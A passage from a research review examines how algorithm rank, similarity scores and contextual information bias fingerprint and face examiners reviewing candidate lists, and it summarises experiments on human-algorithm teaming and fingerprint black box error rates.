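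How to interpret the false identifications depends on whether a second examiner verified them. The abstracts report the conclusions of the examiners who received the lists and don't mention verification. If nobody verified the identifications, the results show how often the first examiner errs, and verification might have caught some of those errors before a laboratory reported them. The chance of catching an error depends on what the verifier knows, because a verifier who hears that the print was the top AFIS candidate has the same reason as the first examiner to expect a match.

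### No effect of the match's score

In the 2011 report, Dror and Wertheim found that examiners were "unaffected by the scores of the matching prints". The abstract of the 2012 paper does not mention scores.

The finding covers only matching prints. It suggests that a high score did not help examiners recognise a true match and that a low score did not lead them to dismiss one. It doesn't address the greater worry about scores, which is that a high score beside a close non-match could persuade an examiner to identify an innocent person.

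Researchers also can't easily move a match without creating a problem with its score. Suppose the AFIS gives the match a score of 3,000 and the best wrong candidate 900. If the researchers move the match to the bottom of the list and keep its score, the examiner sees the scores fall from 900 and then jump to 3,000. This would draw attention to the match and could hide part of the effect of position. If they instead give the match a score low enough to keep the column falling, an effect of the score could be mistaken for an effect of position. To separate the two effects, they would need to give different scores to matches in the same position.

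A null result is also hard to interpret if the scores came from the AFIS. High scores tend to go with clear prints and close agreement, so examiners should miss fewer high-scoring matches even if they never look at the numbers. Finding no relationship between scores and misses would suggest that the matches all had fairly similar scores, or that there were too few misses to reveal a difference. Researchers could better test whether the displayed score matters by assigning scores independently of the prints. A later experiment with candidate lists of faces used random scores for this purpose.

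The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Suppose 2,000 of the lists contained a match, the match had a high score in half of them and a low score in the other half, and examiners missed 15% of the matches in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +3 percentage points. This assumes that every decision was independent, and the interval would be somewhat wider if some examiners responded to scores and others did not. The null result is therefore evidence only against a large effect of the match's score.

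Gibb and Riemen warn that the score can influence examiners and bias the comparison, and they call for more research on removing it. The null result doesn't rule out their concern, which also covers the scores of wrong candidates. But the experiment doesn't support it either, and an agency that hides scores because of the 2012 paper would be relying on a finding about position in the list.

### Replication and later work

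No one appears to have replicated or reanalyzed the experiment, or published a detailed criticism of it, so the evidence from routine fingerprint casework comes from one team and 23 examiners. The large number of lists makes the estimates for those examiners more precise, but it does little to show how much examiners elsewhere would differ from them.

Three members of the team later ran another covert study, which tested whether seeing an exemplar changes an examiner's view of the latent print (Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, 2013, *Cognitive and contextual influences in determination of latent fingerprint suitability*). Examiners judged some latent prints alone and others next to a matching or nonmatching exemplar. A nonmatching exemplar made them more likely to treat the latent print as suitable for comparison, even when it was highly unsuitable. A matching exemplar made them more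 likely to treat it as questionable, even when it was highly suitable.

When an exemplar was present, the researchers had to infer whether the examiner found the latent print suitable. They took a decision of match or non-match to mean that the examiner found it suitable, and an inconclusive decision to mean that the examiner found it questionable. But an examiner may also be inconclusive because the comparison is hard, so the result for matching exemplars may have little to do with suitability. A simpler reading is that examiners often held back from identifying true matches, but were willing to reach firm conclusions about wrong candidates when the latent print was one they should perhaps have set aside.

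Both tendencies could affect decisions about an AFIS list, since the examiner compares every candidate with the latent print. They could explain why examiners judged some matches inconclusive at every position in the list. They cannot explain why examiners treated the same kind of match differently at the top and the bottom, because neither tendency depends on rank.

Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues also found weaker effects among examiners certified by the International Association for Identification, the main professional body for the field. They suggest that training may reduce the influence of context. If it also reduces the influence of list position, the size of the effect in the list experiment depends partly on how many of the 23 examiners were certified, and the effect could be smaller in a laboratory that requires certification.

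The best AFIS software has also become much more accurate since the experiment. If examiners' expectations cause the effect, examiners who use this software should be more likely than the 23 in the experiment to miss any given low-ranked match, although they will see fewer of them.

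## Laboratory experiments: reviewing lists of candidate faces

The fingerprint experiment did not settle whether a high score can lead an examiner to accept a wrong candidate. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), Cecelia Stewart and Jeff Kukucka of Towson University addressed that question by randomly assigning scores to lists of three faces. Participants rated a face as more like the culprit's when it had a high score, but were no more likely to pick it.

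The participants were members of the public. Two earlier experiments tested professionals on longer lists, but measured overall accuracy and the effect of list length, not the effect of rank or scores.

### Random scores beside wrong faces

Stewart and Kukucka recruited 156 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and excluded seven who guessed the study's purpose. The other 149 played facial examiners in two simulated searches. In one, they saw a surveillance image of an armed robber and three candidates that a face recognition program had supposedly returned. The researchers had found the candidates through reverse image searches, and all three were presumably innocent.

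The candidates appeared on one web page, each next to the probe image and labeled with a "biometric confidence score" out of 100. The first candidate always scored 98, the second 90 and the third 84. The faces were in random order, so any face could have any of the scores. Participants took as long as they liked, rated each face's similarity to the probe from 1 to 7, and then either picked the robber or answered "none of them".

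In the other search, each candidate came with a biographical detail instead of a score. One had supposedly been convicted of similar crimes, one had been in prison when the robbery took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. The researchers also assigned these details at random.

| Information beside the face | Mean similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of wrong identifications |
|---|---|---|
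| Score of 98, first candidate | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90, second candidate | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84, third candidate | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

Neither list contained the true source, so every identification was wrong. The 110 people who identified someone in the search with scores split almost evenly among the candidates marked 98 (38 people), 90 (35) and 84 (37). The ratings, however, fell with each step down in score, and both drops were larger than chance would easily explain.

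### Why the scores changed ratings but not choices

The even split is surprising given the ratings. If everyone had picked the face they rated highest, nearly half the choices should have gone to the candidate marked 98. This rough estimate assumes that each person's three ratings were independent and that people who picked someone rated the faces like everyone else. With 110 choices, the 95% confidence interval for that candidate's share runs from about 26% to 43%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

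Participants may have partly copied the score into their rating. Someone who has just read "98" and is then asked for a number may give a higher one without seeing the face any differently. Choosing a face did not require a number, so participants could not copy the score into that answer. One of the three faces may also have looked more like the robber than the others, so that many people picked it whatever its score. In a pilot test without scores, students had given the three faces average ratings between 2.95 and 3.73. Because each face could have any of the three scores, choices based on the faces alone would have been spread evenly across the scores.

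Given the confidence interval, the score of 98 could have raised a candidate's share of the wrong choices by up to ten percentage points above an equal third. Its effect was probably smaller than that of the criminal record in the other search.

The experiment also could not detect whether scores made people more willing to identify someone without steering them to a particular candidate. Every participant in this search saw scores, and even the lowest was 84 out of 100, which looks like a strong match. Some of the 37 people who chose the candidate marked 84 might have answered "none of them" if the score had been 30 or if they had seen no score. To measure this effect, the researchers would have needed a second group that saw the same faces with low scores or none.

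About 74% of participants identified someone in the search with scores, compared with 57% in the search with biographies. The two searches used different faces, so this gap is not good evidence that scores lower the threshold for identification. The pilot students had rated the candidates in the search with scores as closer to their probe than those in the search with biographies. The main participants gave somewhat higher ratings than the pilot students in both searches, so the scores probably did not cause the overall increase.

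### Limits of the experiment

The first candidate always had the highest score, so ratings could have fallen because of display position rather than score. People might rate the first face generously and become stricter once they have others to compare it with. Giving the 98 to the second or third candidate for some participants would have separated the two explanations. This matters less for the choices, because people did not choose the first candidate noticeably more often even though it had both the highest score and the first position. Neither is therefore likely to have had a large effect on choices, unless one cancelled out the other.

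Many participants seem to have paid little attention to the details. At the end, they picked out the true statements from a list of six, including one about whether anyone had served in the Coast Guard. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude anyone who made two or more errors, but only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two, so they kept everyone. Inattention usually weakens an effect, so it might help explain the even split. It also makes the ratings harder to interpret, because people who barely noticed the scores could still have responded to position.

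Each participant judged only one list with scores, and everyone saw the same four photographs. A different robber and three different candidates might have given a different result. A peer reviewer of Stewart and Kukucka's paper added that people who judge a single list cannot learn how reliable the scores are. Professionals can learn this, and if their system usually gives the true source the highest score, they have more reason than the participants did to trust it. However, the reviewer also cited evidence that forensic examiners are more cautious than untrained people, and argued that the quick judgments in the experiment were closer to a passport officer's work than to a forensic comparison. The scores could therefore influence professionals more or less than they influenced the participants.

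Because no list contained a true match, the experiment also could not show whether scores help people find one. Accurate scores might prevent some misses even if they caused some false identifications, and an agency would need to know the number of each.

### Why a criminal record had more influence

In the search with biographies, the candidate with the supposed record of similar crimes drew 43 of the 84 wrong identifications. The biographies had a weaker effect on the ratings, where the overall test fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). The scores, by contrast, affected ratings more clearly than choices.

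This could be because participants finally had to say which candidate they believed had committed the crime, which is a question about guilt as well as resemblance. A record of similar robberies is a reason to suspect someone even if he looks no more like the robber, whereas a similarity score is only about the face. Some participants may have chosen the man with the record because they thought it made him more likely to be guilty. That would still be a serious problem in a face comparison, because the police might then count his record twice.

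Another 22 participants picked the man who had supposedly been in prison at the time of the robbery. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some noticed he had been in prison but not when, and took this as a sign of guilt.

Race also confounds the comparison between scores and biographies. The search with scores showed only White men, the search with biographies showed only Black men, and 69% of the participants were White. People find it harder to identify faces of another race, and bias tends to have more influence on hard judgments. The criminal record may have mattered more than the score because the faces were harder to compare, because people respond more to stories than to numbers, or for both reasons. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that biographies are more dangerous than scores. Stewart and Kukucka's advice to hide scores from users rests on the change in ratings, not on any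 increase in false identifications.

### How well people review shuffled lists without scores

Australian passport officers use face recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under a false name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how accurately people review the software's results. They used real passport photographs as probes and had commercial software find the eight most similar faces among more than a million other passport holders. On half the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older passport photograph of the applicant. They then arranged the faces in random order. Their description of the display mentions photographs but not scores.

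Participants therefore had no rank to rely on, so the results show how well people perform using only the faces. In the main comparison, each person judged 180 lists and had up to 18 seconds for each.

| Group | Number of people | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Facial reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

Overall, the reviewers did no better than if they had answered "not there" every time or always picked the software's top candidate. Because half the lists had no match, always answering "not there" would have scored 50%, and always picking the top candidate would have scored at most 50%. The reviewers did find some of the matches, which they could not have done by always answering "not there".

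Examiners did better than the other groups because they made fewer false identifications. When the source was not on the list, they were correct about 25 percentage points more often. When the source was on the list, they found it about 18 points more often, mainly because they picked a wrong face less often. But they were about as likely as the other groups to decide that the source was absent when it was on the list. If the same holds in casework, having examiners instead of reviewers check the lists would protect innocent people more than it would reduce misses.

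The average for examiners is uncertain because only seven took part and their scores varied widely. The average for similar examiners could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 85%. Among all the passport staff, individual accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%, and years of service did not predict it.

The 18-second limit may have hurt the examiners more than the others, since examiners normally compare faces feature by feature. It was probably not the main reason untrained people did poorly. In White and colleagues' first experiment, 36 students had no time limit on individual lists and still judged only 45.1% of adult lists, 41.1% of adolescent lists and 39.0% of child lists correctly.

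Real searches could be easier or harder than these. The researchers inserted the applicant's older photograph whether or not the software would have listed it. For adults, the two photographs were almost ten years apart on average, so in practice reviewers might never have seen some of the matches. However, passport photographs are far clearer than most images from street cameras. Matches are also much rarer in real passport work, where by one estimate 1 in 400 applications is fraudulent. If the prevalence effect found with fingerprints also applies here, officers would miss a larger share of matches than they did in the experiment.

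An agency that shuffled its lists and hid the scores should therefore still expect many errors, especially from staff with little training. White and colleagues had no group that saw the ranked order and scores, so it is unknown how many more errors staff would make with both visible. They also did not report whether errors varied with a face's position on the screen. Because they positioned the faces at random, their data would allow a fair test of this, but position may matter less when eight faces are visible at once than when an examiner works through fingerprints one by one.

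### Longer lists

Longer candidate lists have more low positions, so list length is relevant to the effect of rank. *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) reports two experiments that varied list length, one with inexperienced facial reviewers and one with experienced reviewers. According to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026), the experienced reviewers were Australian government employees who compared faces as part of their job, and their lists contained 10, 50 or 100 faces.

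In both groups, lists of 100 faces led to more false identifications and fewer correct ones. People also took longer and were less confident. The abstract gives no error rates. It also does not specify whether the faces were ordered by similarity or shown with scores, so the result cannot be attributed to either.

Longer lists should produce more false identifications even if reviewers keep the same threshold. Suppose a reviewer has a 1% chance of mistaking any given wrong face for the source. If the source isn't on the list, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10% with 10 faces, 39% with 50 and 63% with 100. The rise would be less steep on a real list, because the faces further down look less like the probe.

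Correct identifications may have fallen because reviewers tired, picked a wrong face before they reached the right one, or searched the lower part of the list less carefully. The last of these would be an effect of position like the one in the fingerprint experiment. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would have to compare how often people found the source at each position within lists of the same length.

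Heyer and colleagues also found that accurate responses tended to be quick. When people searched the list without finding a match, they often went on to guess, and these guesses were error-prone. This seems to be the opposite of what Busey and colleagues found for fingerprints, where short comparisons were linked to missed identifications, but the tasks differ. An obvious match in a list of faces can end the search at once, while a hard list takes longer and produces more errors. Slow responses may therefore reflect difficulty, in which case telling reviewers to hurry would not make them more accurate.

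Scores and rank may do the most harm when reviewers are guessing. A reviewer who has looked through 100 faces without recognising anyone has little basis for choosing, so a high score or a place at the top could sway the choice. Nobody seems to have tested this. If it is right, scores should influence slow decisions more than fast ones, and should have more influence with long lists than with Stewart and Kukucka's lists of three.

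Long lists would be worth using despite these drawbacks if they often contained a source that a short list would miss. That is unlikely with an accurate algorithm and a good photograph, so the extra 90 faces mostly add chances for a mistake. Examiners have more reason to look further when the system is old or the image is poor.

### Close non-matches from better software and larger databases

The faces on a list also become harder to tell apart as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm is better at finding close non-matches as well as true matches. Eden Clothier and colleagues compared lists from older and newer algorithms in a 2024 study, which Argueta and colleagues summarise. With lists from the newer algorithms, examiners found the source less often when it was present and rejected the list less often when the source was absent.

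Better software gives reviewers more reason to trust the top candidate. But when the person being searched for is not in the database, the top candidate is also a closer lookalike, which makes it harder to reject. Reviewers might then rely more on the algorithm when they most need to check its results.

The same problem may appear in White and colleagues' data. Participants judged 52.3% of lists correctly for non-Caucasian faces and 48.1% for Caucasian faces, the opposite of what earlier studies of other-race faces would have predicted. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more Caucasian faces to search for lookalikes. The researchers suggest this as a possible explanation, but did not design the experiment to test it.

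Argueta and colleagues tested the effect of database size using police-style photo lineups. First, 104 students learned a face by sorting photographs of it from photographs of other people. After a short break, they saw six faces one at a time, in random order, without being told how an algorithm had ranked them. In the lineups that did not include the person they had learned, one face was the top-ranked wrong candidate from a search of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. The other five had ranked 21st to 25th in the 5,000-photograph database, after some exclusions.

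The students picked the top-ranked wrong face in about 8% of lineups when it came from the smallest database, 9% when it came from the middle one and 20% when it came from the largest. In lineups with a face from the largest database, each of the other five faces received about 8% of the choices on average, so the top-ranked face was picked more than twice as often as the average for the others, even though the students did not know which face it was.

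Witnesses who rely on memory have a harder task than reviewers who can look at the probe image, so these percentages do not apply to candidate lists, but the pattern probably does. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) also reports that reviewers comparing single pairs of faces accepted more wrong faces when the algorithm had given them higher similarity scores. Both results suggest that similarity alone can produce extra false identifications at rank 1, as it could have done in the fingerprint experiment.

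No one appears to have published an experiment that varies the rank or scores shown to professional face reviewers. Heyer and Semmler may have come closest, in conference talks they gave with a colleague in 2012 and 2013 on whether "decision aids" help people match one face against many. The University of Adelaide's profile of Heyer lists the talks only by title and doesn't name the aids or give the results.

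## Laboratory experiments: judging one face pair alongside an algorithm's verdict or score

Several research teams have run experiments without a candidate list. They show people one pair of faces with an algorithm's verdict or score, and ask whether both photographs show the same person. Because there is only one candidate, rank and displayed position cannot affect the answer.

In these experiments, people moved towards the algorithm's verdict whether it was right or wrong. Accurate algorithms made them more accurate overall, but also led them to accept some mistakes they would have avoided alone. In one study, a similarity score seemed to bias people less than a bare "match" or "mismatch", which complicates the case for hiding scores. The participants were students and members of the public, not forensic examiners.

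### Response bias and sensitivity

A verdict could shift people's threshold for answering "same" (response bias) or change their ability to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones (sensitivity). Researchers calculate both from H, the share of matched pairs that a person calls "same", and F, the share of mismatched pairs that the person calls "same". The function z converts each rate to a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

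Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A person who only guesses has a d′ of 0. A criterion of 0 means the person favours neither answer, and a negative criterion means they lean towards "same".

Suppose someone calls 84% of matched pairs and 16% of mismatched pairs "same". Their d′ is 2 and their criterion is 0. If seeing the algorithm's verdict of "same" raises those rates to 93% and 31%, their d′ is still 2 but their criterion is −0.5. They find more of the matches and make almost twice as many false identifications, but their ability to compare faces is unchanged.

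### Verdicts that are often wrong

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments with 30 students each. The task imitated the work of border staff who supervise automatic passport gates. Each student judged 210 face pairs, 15 of them mismatches, and every pair had the label "same", "different" or "unresolved". The label was right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the other 20%.

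The students in the first experiment were told to ignore the labels. Those in the second were told that most labels were right but some were wrong, and that they should check each pair carefully. In the table, d′ and c are rough values calculated from the group averages.

| Instruction | Label | Matched pairs called "same" | Mismatched pairs called "same" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | "Same" | 81% | 39% | 1.2 | −0.3 |
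| Ignore the labels | "Unresolved" | 76% | 37% | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Ignore the labels | "Different" | 72% | 31% | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Check each pair | "Same" | 85% | 52% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Check each pair | "Unresolved" | 74% | 31% | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Check each pair | "Different" | 66% | 30% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The labels hardly changed sensitivity but clearly changed the criterion. Students could not fully ignore the labels even when they tried. The labels seem to have had more influence on the students who were checking them, although the difference between the two experiments could be due to chance. If the difference is real, telling reviewers to verify an algorithm's output may make them more likely to agree with it.

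In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann first built up the students' trust by showing them no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs and, for half of those pairs, telling them whether their answer was correct. Wrong labels appeared among the last 70 pairs. Accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one for matched pairs, and 39 points lower for mismatched pairs. The second figure is very uncertain because each student saw only one mismatched pair with a wrong label in that block. The situation is realistic, though, since an examiner with a good system also sees a wrong top candidate after a long run of right ones.

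The students in this experiment also tended to answer "same" when the label was "unresolved". Their accuracy on mismatched pairs with that label fell as low as 40%, compared with 63% and 69% in the other two experiments. The feedback had probably taught them that nearly all the pairs matched, which would make this a prevalence effect rather than a response to any particular label.

Fysh and Bindemann's students may have made more mistakes because the labels drew their attention away from the faces, which would lower their sensitivity. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested for such a drop in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult face pairs on paper. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that the faces belonged to different people to certain that they belonged to the same person. One group saw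 only the faces. The others also saw a prior decision, which the researchers attributed to either a computer or a human.

For each pair, half of these volunteers saw the decision "same" and the other half saw "different", so the decisions were right half the time and contained no useful information. The researchers excluded 33 people who had misjudged easy pairs of celebrities, leaving 343.

| Prior decision | Matched pairs called "same" | Mismatched pairs called "same" | d′ | c |
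|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The prior decision mainly affected response bias. The criterion differed clearly between "same" and "different" prior decisions, while the differences in d′ were within the range of chance. A small loss of sensitivity is still possible, since d′ was lowest when the prior decision was "same". Howard and colleagues describe the effect on bias as a full step on the rating scale, but this applies only near the middle of the scale. The average rating moved by 0.39 points. Even so, participants gave about 50% more false "same" answers to mismatched pairs when the prior decision was "same" than when it was "different".

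Whether the decision was attributed to a human or a computer made almost no difference. The gap in false "same" answers was 8.3 percentage points for human decisions and 8.7 for computer decisions. Yet 18% of volunteers asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify a person, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. People's stated trust in a source may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

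In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with a memory task. They showed 195 people short clips styled as security footage, each followed by a photograph. Before some photographs, participants read that a "super-recognizer", someone exceptionally good at recognizing faces, had judged that the face did or did not match. When the photograph showed a different person, participants wrongly accepted it as a match about 25% of the time after reading that it matched and 17% after reading that it did not. A colleague's opinion could therefore bias an examiner even if the agency hides its algorithm's output.

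### Accurate verdicts and the people who overrule them

The verdicts in these studies were wrong far more often than those of a modern face recognition system. The researchers had also assigned the verdicts without regard to difficulty, whereas a real algorithm tends to fail on pairs whose scores are close to its threshold. Carragher and Hancock (2022) tried to make the verdicts more realistic in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*.

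In five experiments, members of the British public judged 84 face pairs alone and then another 84. In the second half, some participants saw the algorithm's verdict on each pair, while a control group saw a message that the system was offline. Half the pairs were mismatches. The real algorithm had judged all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers created errors by reversing some of its verdicts. In the first four experiments, they reversed the verdicts on the pairs closest to its threshold. In the last, they reversed verdicts on pairs that people find either very easy or very hard.

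| Algorithm's accuracy | What participants saw or knew | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Verdict | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Verdict and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Verdict | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Verdict, with accuracy not disclosed | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5% | Verdict, wrong only on easy pairs | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | Verdict, wrong only on hard pairs | 76.5% | 83.1% |
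| 54.8% | Verdict | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Verdict, with accuracy not disclosed | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Every group whose algorithm was more than 90% accurate improved in the second half, but none matched the algorithm. The control groups did not improve. In the first experiment, someone who accepted every verdict would have made 2 mistakes in 84 pairs. Participants made about 14 on average, so they must have overruled about a dozen correct verdicts, even though they knew how accurate the algorithm was.

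Participants also missed the algorithm's errors. When the first experiment's algorithm was wrong, participants were about 5 percentage points less accurate on matched pairs and 15 points less accurate on mismatched pairs than when working alone. Only four pairs carried wrong verdicts, so these figures are rough. The last experiment gives stronger evidence, with 16 easy pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly unaided. Accuracy on these pairs still fell when the verdict was wrong, so an agency cannot assume that a human reviewer will catch an algorithm's obvious mistakes.

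The worst algorithm did little harm, perhaps because participants noticed its many errors and gave it less weight. This finding is less reassuring for a system that is usually right, because users who rarely see errors have little reason to become wary.

In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, participants' average d′ rose from 1.67 to 2.34 with the algorithm's help, while Howard and colleagues found no improvement in sensitivity. The two results are compatible because Carragher and Hancock calculated d′ across all verdicts together, so a person who moves towards correct verdicts will appear more sensitive even if they don't see the faces any better.

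For example, an unbiased person with a d′ of 1.67 would judge about 80% of pairs correctly alone. If this person's criterion shifts by 0.35 in favour of each verdict, they will be right on about 88% of pairs with a correct verdict and 69% of pairs with a wrong one. With an algorithm that is right 97.6% of the time, their measured d′ rises to about 2.3, close to what the participants achieved. If the verdicts were right only half the time, the same shift would lower their accuracy slightly, to about 78%. A shift in response bias on each pair can therefore explain both results. It also explains why the algorithm did not change participants' overall leaning towards "same" or "different" compared with the control group, since it gave both verdicts equally often.

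In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) had 160 Americans judge 40 face pairs alone and 40 with an algorithm that was right on 95% of pairs. Participants' average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the algorithm. The median gain was 10 percentage points for the 130 participants who had said they trusted the algorithm and about 6 for the other 30.

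Participants who trusted the algorithm were also misled more often by its errors. Without a verdict, both groups correctly judged about 78% of the pairs the algorithm got wrong. When they saw the algorithm's wrong verdict, this fell to 53% among those who trusted it and 67% among those who did not. The comparison was exploratory and each person saw only two errors, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is what one would expect if trust makes people follow both good and bad advice. An agency that encourages its staff to trust an algorithm may improve their accuracy on most pairs but catch fewer of the algorithm's errors.

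Fifteen participants got all 40 aided pairs right, accepting the algorithm's 38 correct verdicts and rejecting its two wrong ones. They had averaged 86% alone, somewhat better than the whole group. Carragher and colleagues suggest that some people may be especially suited to this work. Luck probably played a part too, because three other participants had perfect scores alone but not with the algorithm's help.

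### A score compared with a bare verdict

A verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, tested whether a similarity score would help. They recruited people in London to judge 160 pairs of male faces, 16 of them mismatched. Participants knew that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the algorithm had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. The algorithm made no errors in this experiment.

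The 110 participants judged each pair twice, first alone and then with the algorithm's output. For 54 of them, the output was a score from 0 to 1, and they were told that 0.5 was the threshold for a match. The other 56 saw only the word "match" or "mismatch". Both kinds of output improved sensitivity by about the same amount, but no participant reached the algorithm's perfect accuracy.

Participants who saw verdicts without scores had a stronger response bias towards "match" than those who saw scores, so they missed more mismatches. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the verdict-only group came to expect matches after a long run of "match" verdicts, while the other group could see from the scores that some of those matches were borderline.

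This explanation is plausible, but the researchers ran the two versions one after the other and did not assign people to them at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. A third group of 111 people judged the same pairs without any algorithm. The people who saw scores leaned less towards "match" than this third group, but the people who saw bare verdicts did not lean significantly more. The scores may therefore have reduced a bias that comes from seeing mostly matched pairs, rather than the verdicts having created one. This is also uncertain, because the third group had already rated the similarity of every pair before deciding whether it matched.

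The evidence that people used the scores is stronger. Participants became much more confident in the algorithm's verdict when its score was far from the threshold, and changed their confidence less when it was close. For matched pairs, the correlation between the score and the change in confidence was 0.68. In the group shown only verdicts, confidence changed by about the same amount whether the hidden score was close to the threshold or far from it. This did no harm in the experiment because the algorithm was always right. But a real system's errors tend to lie near the threshold, so people shown only its verdicts would be too confident in the cases where it is most likely to be wrong.

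Mueller and colleagues recommend always giving users the score, but Carragher and Hancock had found no clear benefit from adding one. Their participants gained 10.4 percentage points with a score and 8.0 without, a difference that could easily be chance. However, participants could answer only "same" or "different", so the experiment would have missed changes in confidence. Stewart and Kukucka's random scores changed people's ratings of faces but not whom they picked. Scores may therefore mainly affect how sure people feel, and change their decisions only when a pair is already close to their threshold.

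### From one pair to a candidate list

These results are a problem for proposals to hide scores. If an algorithm is much more accurate than the people using it, hiding its output keeps its errors from misleading them but also leaves many of their own errors uncorrected. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, the algorithm's help led to about 80 more correct answers per 1,000 pairs.

Forensic examiners would probably gain less from following an algorithm. Members of the public had much to gain because they scored about 76% alone, while the algorithm scored 98%. A trained examiner who scores closer to the algorithm has less to gain. Examiners also have more time and can call a pair inconclusive instead of having to choose between "same" and "different", so an algorithm's influence might turn some exclusions into inconclusive results without producing a false identification. None of these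 studies tested fingerprints. Howard and colleagues suggest that examiners who understand how an algorithm works may learn to use its output well, but they did not test this.

A candidate list also differs from a verdict because the software usually does not declare a match. But if an agency hides the scores and keeps the order, the examiner sees something closer to a bare verdict than to a score. Mueller and colleagues' results suggest that hiding the scores might increase the influence of rank, because the examiner could no longer tell from a low score that the top candidate is weak. No experiment has tested this with a candidate list.

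The possible benefit also depends on how the score is presented. Mueller and colleagues converted their scores to a simple scale and explained the threshold. Their study supports showing scores that users understand, but not necessarily raw scores on a vendor's own scale, which give examiners no such help.

People are also likely to struggle with the pairs that an algorithm gets wrong. Across Carragher and Hancock's matched pairs, the correlation between the algorithm's similarity score and human accuracy was 0.56. For mismatched pairs it was −0.27, meaning people tended to do worse on pairs the algorithm rated as more similar. A misleading score would therefore make a close non-match, which is already hard to judge, even harder.

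The examiner could judge the pair before seeing the algorithm's result, so that the algorithm does not influence the examiner's judgment. Someone would then combine the two results, weighting each by its past accuracy. Carragher and Hancock point to earlier research in which combining independent judgments from people and algorithms gave more accurate results than either alone. Judging first would also keep the examiner's conclusion separate as evidence, so that a court does not count the algorithm's result twice.

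Even examiners who decide before seeing the algorithm's output may not be fully independent of it. Mueller and colleagues' participants always judged a pair before they saw the algorithm's output for it. Yet in the group shown only verdicts, these first judgments quickly shifted towards "match" and stayed there, perhaps because participants had learned what to expect from earlier pairs. Examiners who have come to expect a match at rank 1 could carry that expectation into new cases in the same way.

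## Accuracy tests: examiners' error rates on prints retrieved by database searches

In a recent US test, fingerprint examiners made false identifications on 0.2% of nonmated pairs from database searches. On two unusually misleading pairs, examiners in China did so 16% and 28% of the time. Neither group appears to have seen a candidate list, rank or score, so their error rates give a baseline for examiners without those cues but cannot measure the cues' effect.

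The US test was a black box study, in which researchers give examiners pairs of prints whose origin only the researchers know, and record the answers without asking how the examiners reached them. Zarwell and Dutton, in *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study*, explain that the box includes training, experience, technology and procedure. The error rate reflects all of these together, so it can't show what any one of them contributes unless the researchers vary it.

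### The FBI's 2022 study

According to draft instructions for the test, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, the FBI's fingerprint database grew from about 58 million people in 2009 to 128 million in 2021, while its search software became much more accurate. The FBI Laboratory and the nonprofit research organisation Noblis (2023), in *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022*, told potential participants that wrong candidates near the top of a search might now look much more like the latent print.

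*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reported results for 156 working examiners. Each received 100 pairs from a pool of 300, with exemplars from searches of the FBI's current system, Next Generation Identification (NGI). Twenty of each examiner's pairs were mated and 80 were nonmated. The examiners gave 14,224 responses in total because some did not finish.

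| Response | Mated pairs | Nonmated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value for comparison | 15.8% | 17.2% |

To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 11,394 responses to nonmated pairs, so a false identification rate of 0.2% is roughly 23 errors. One participant made most of them, and the other 155 examiners made at most about 13, or around 0.1% of their nonmated responses. An average error rate can therefore reflect one weak examiner more than the profession as a whole.

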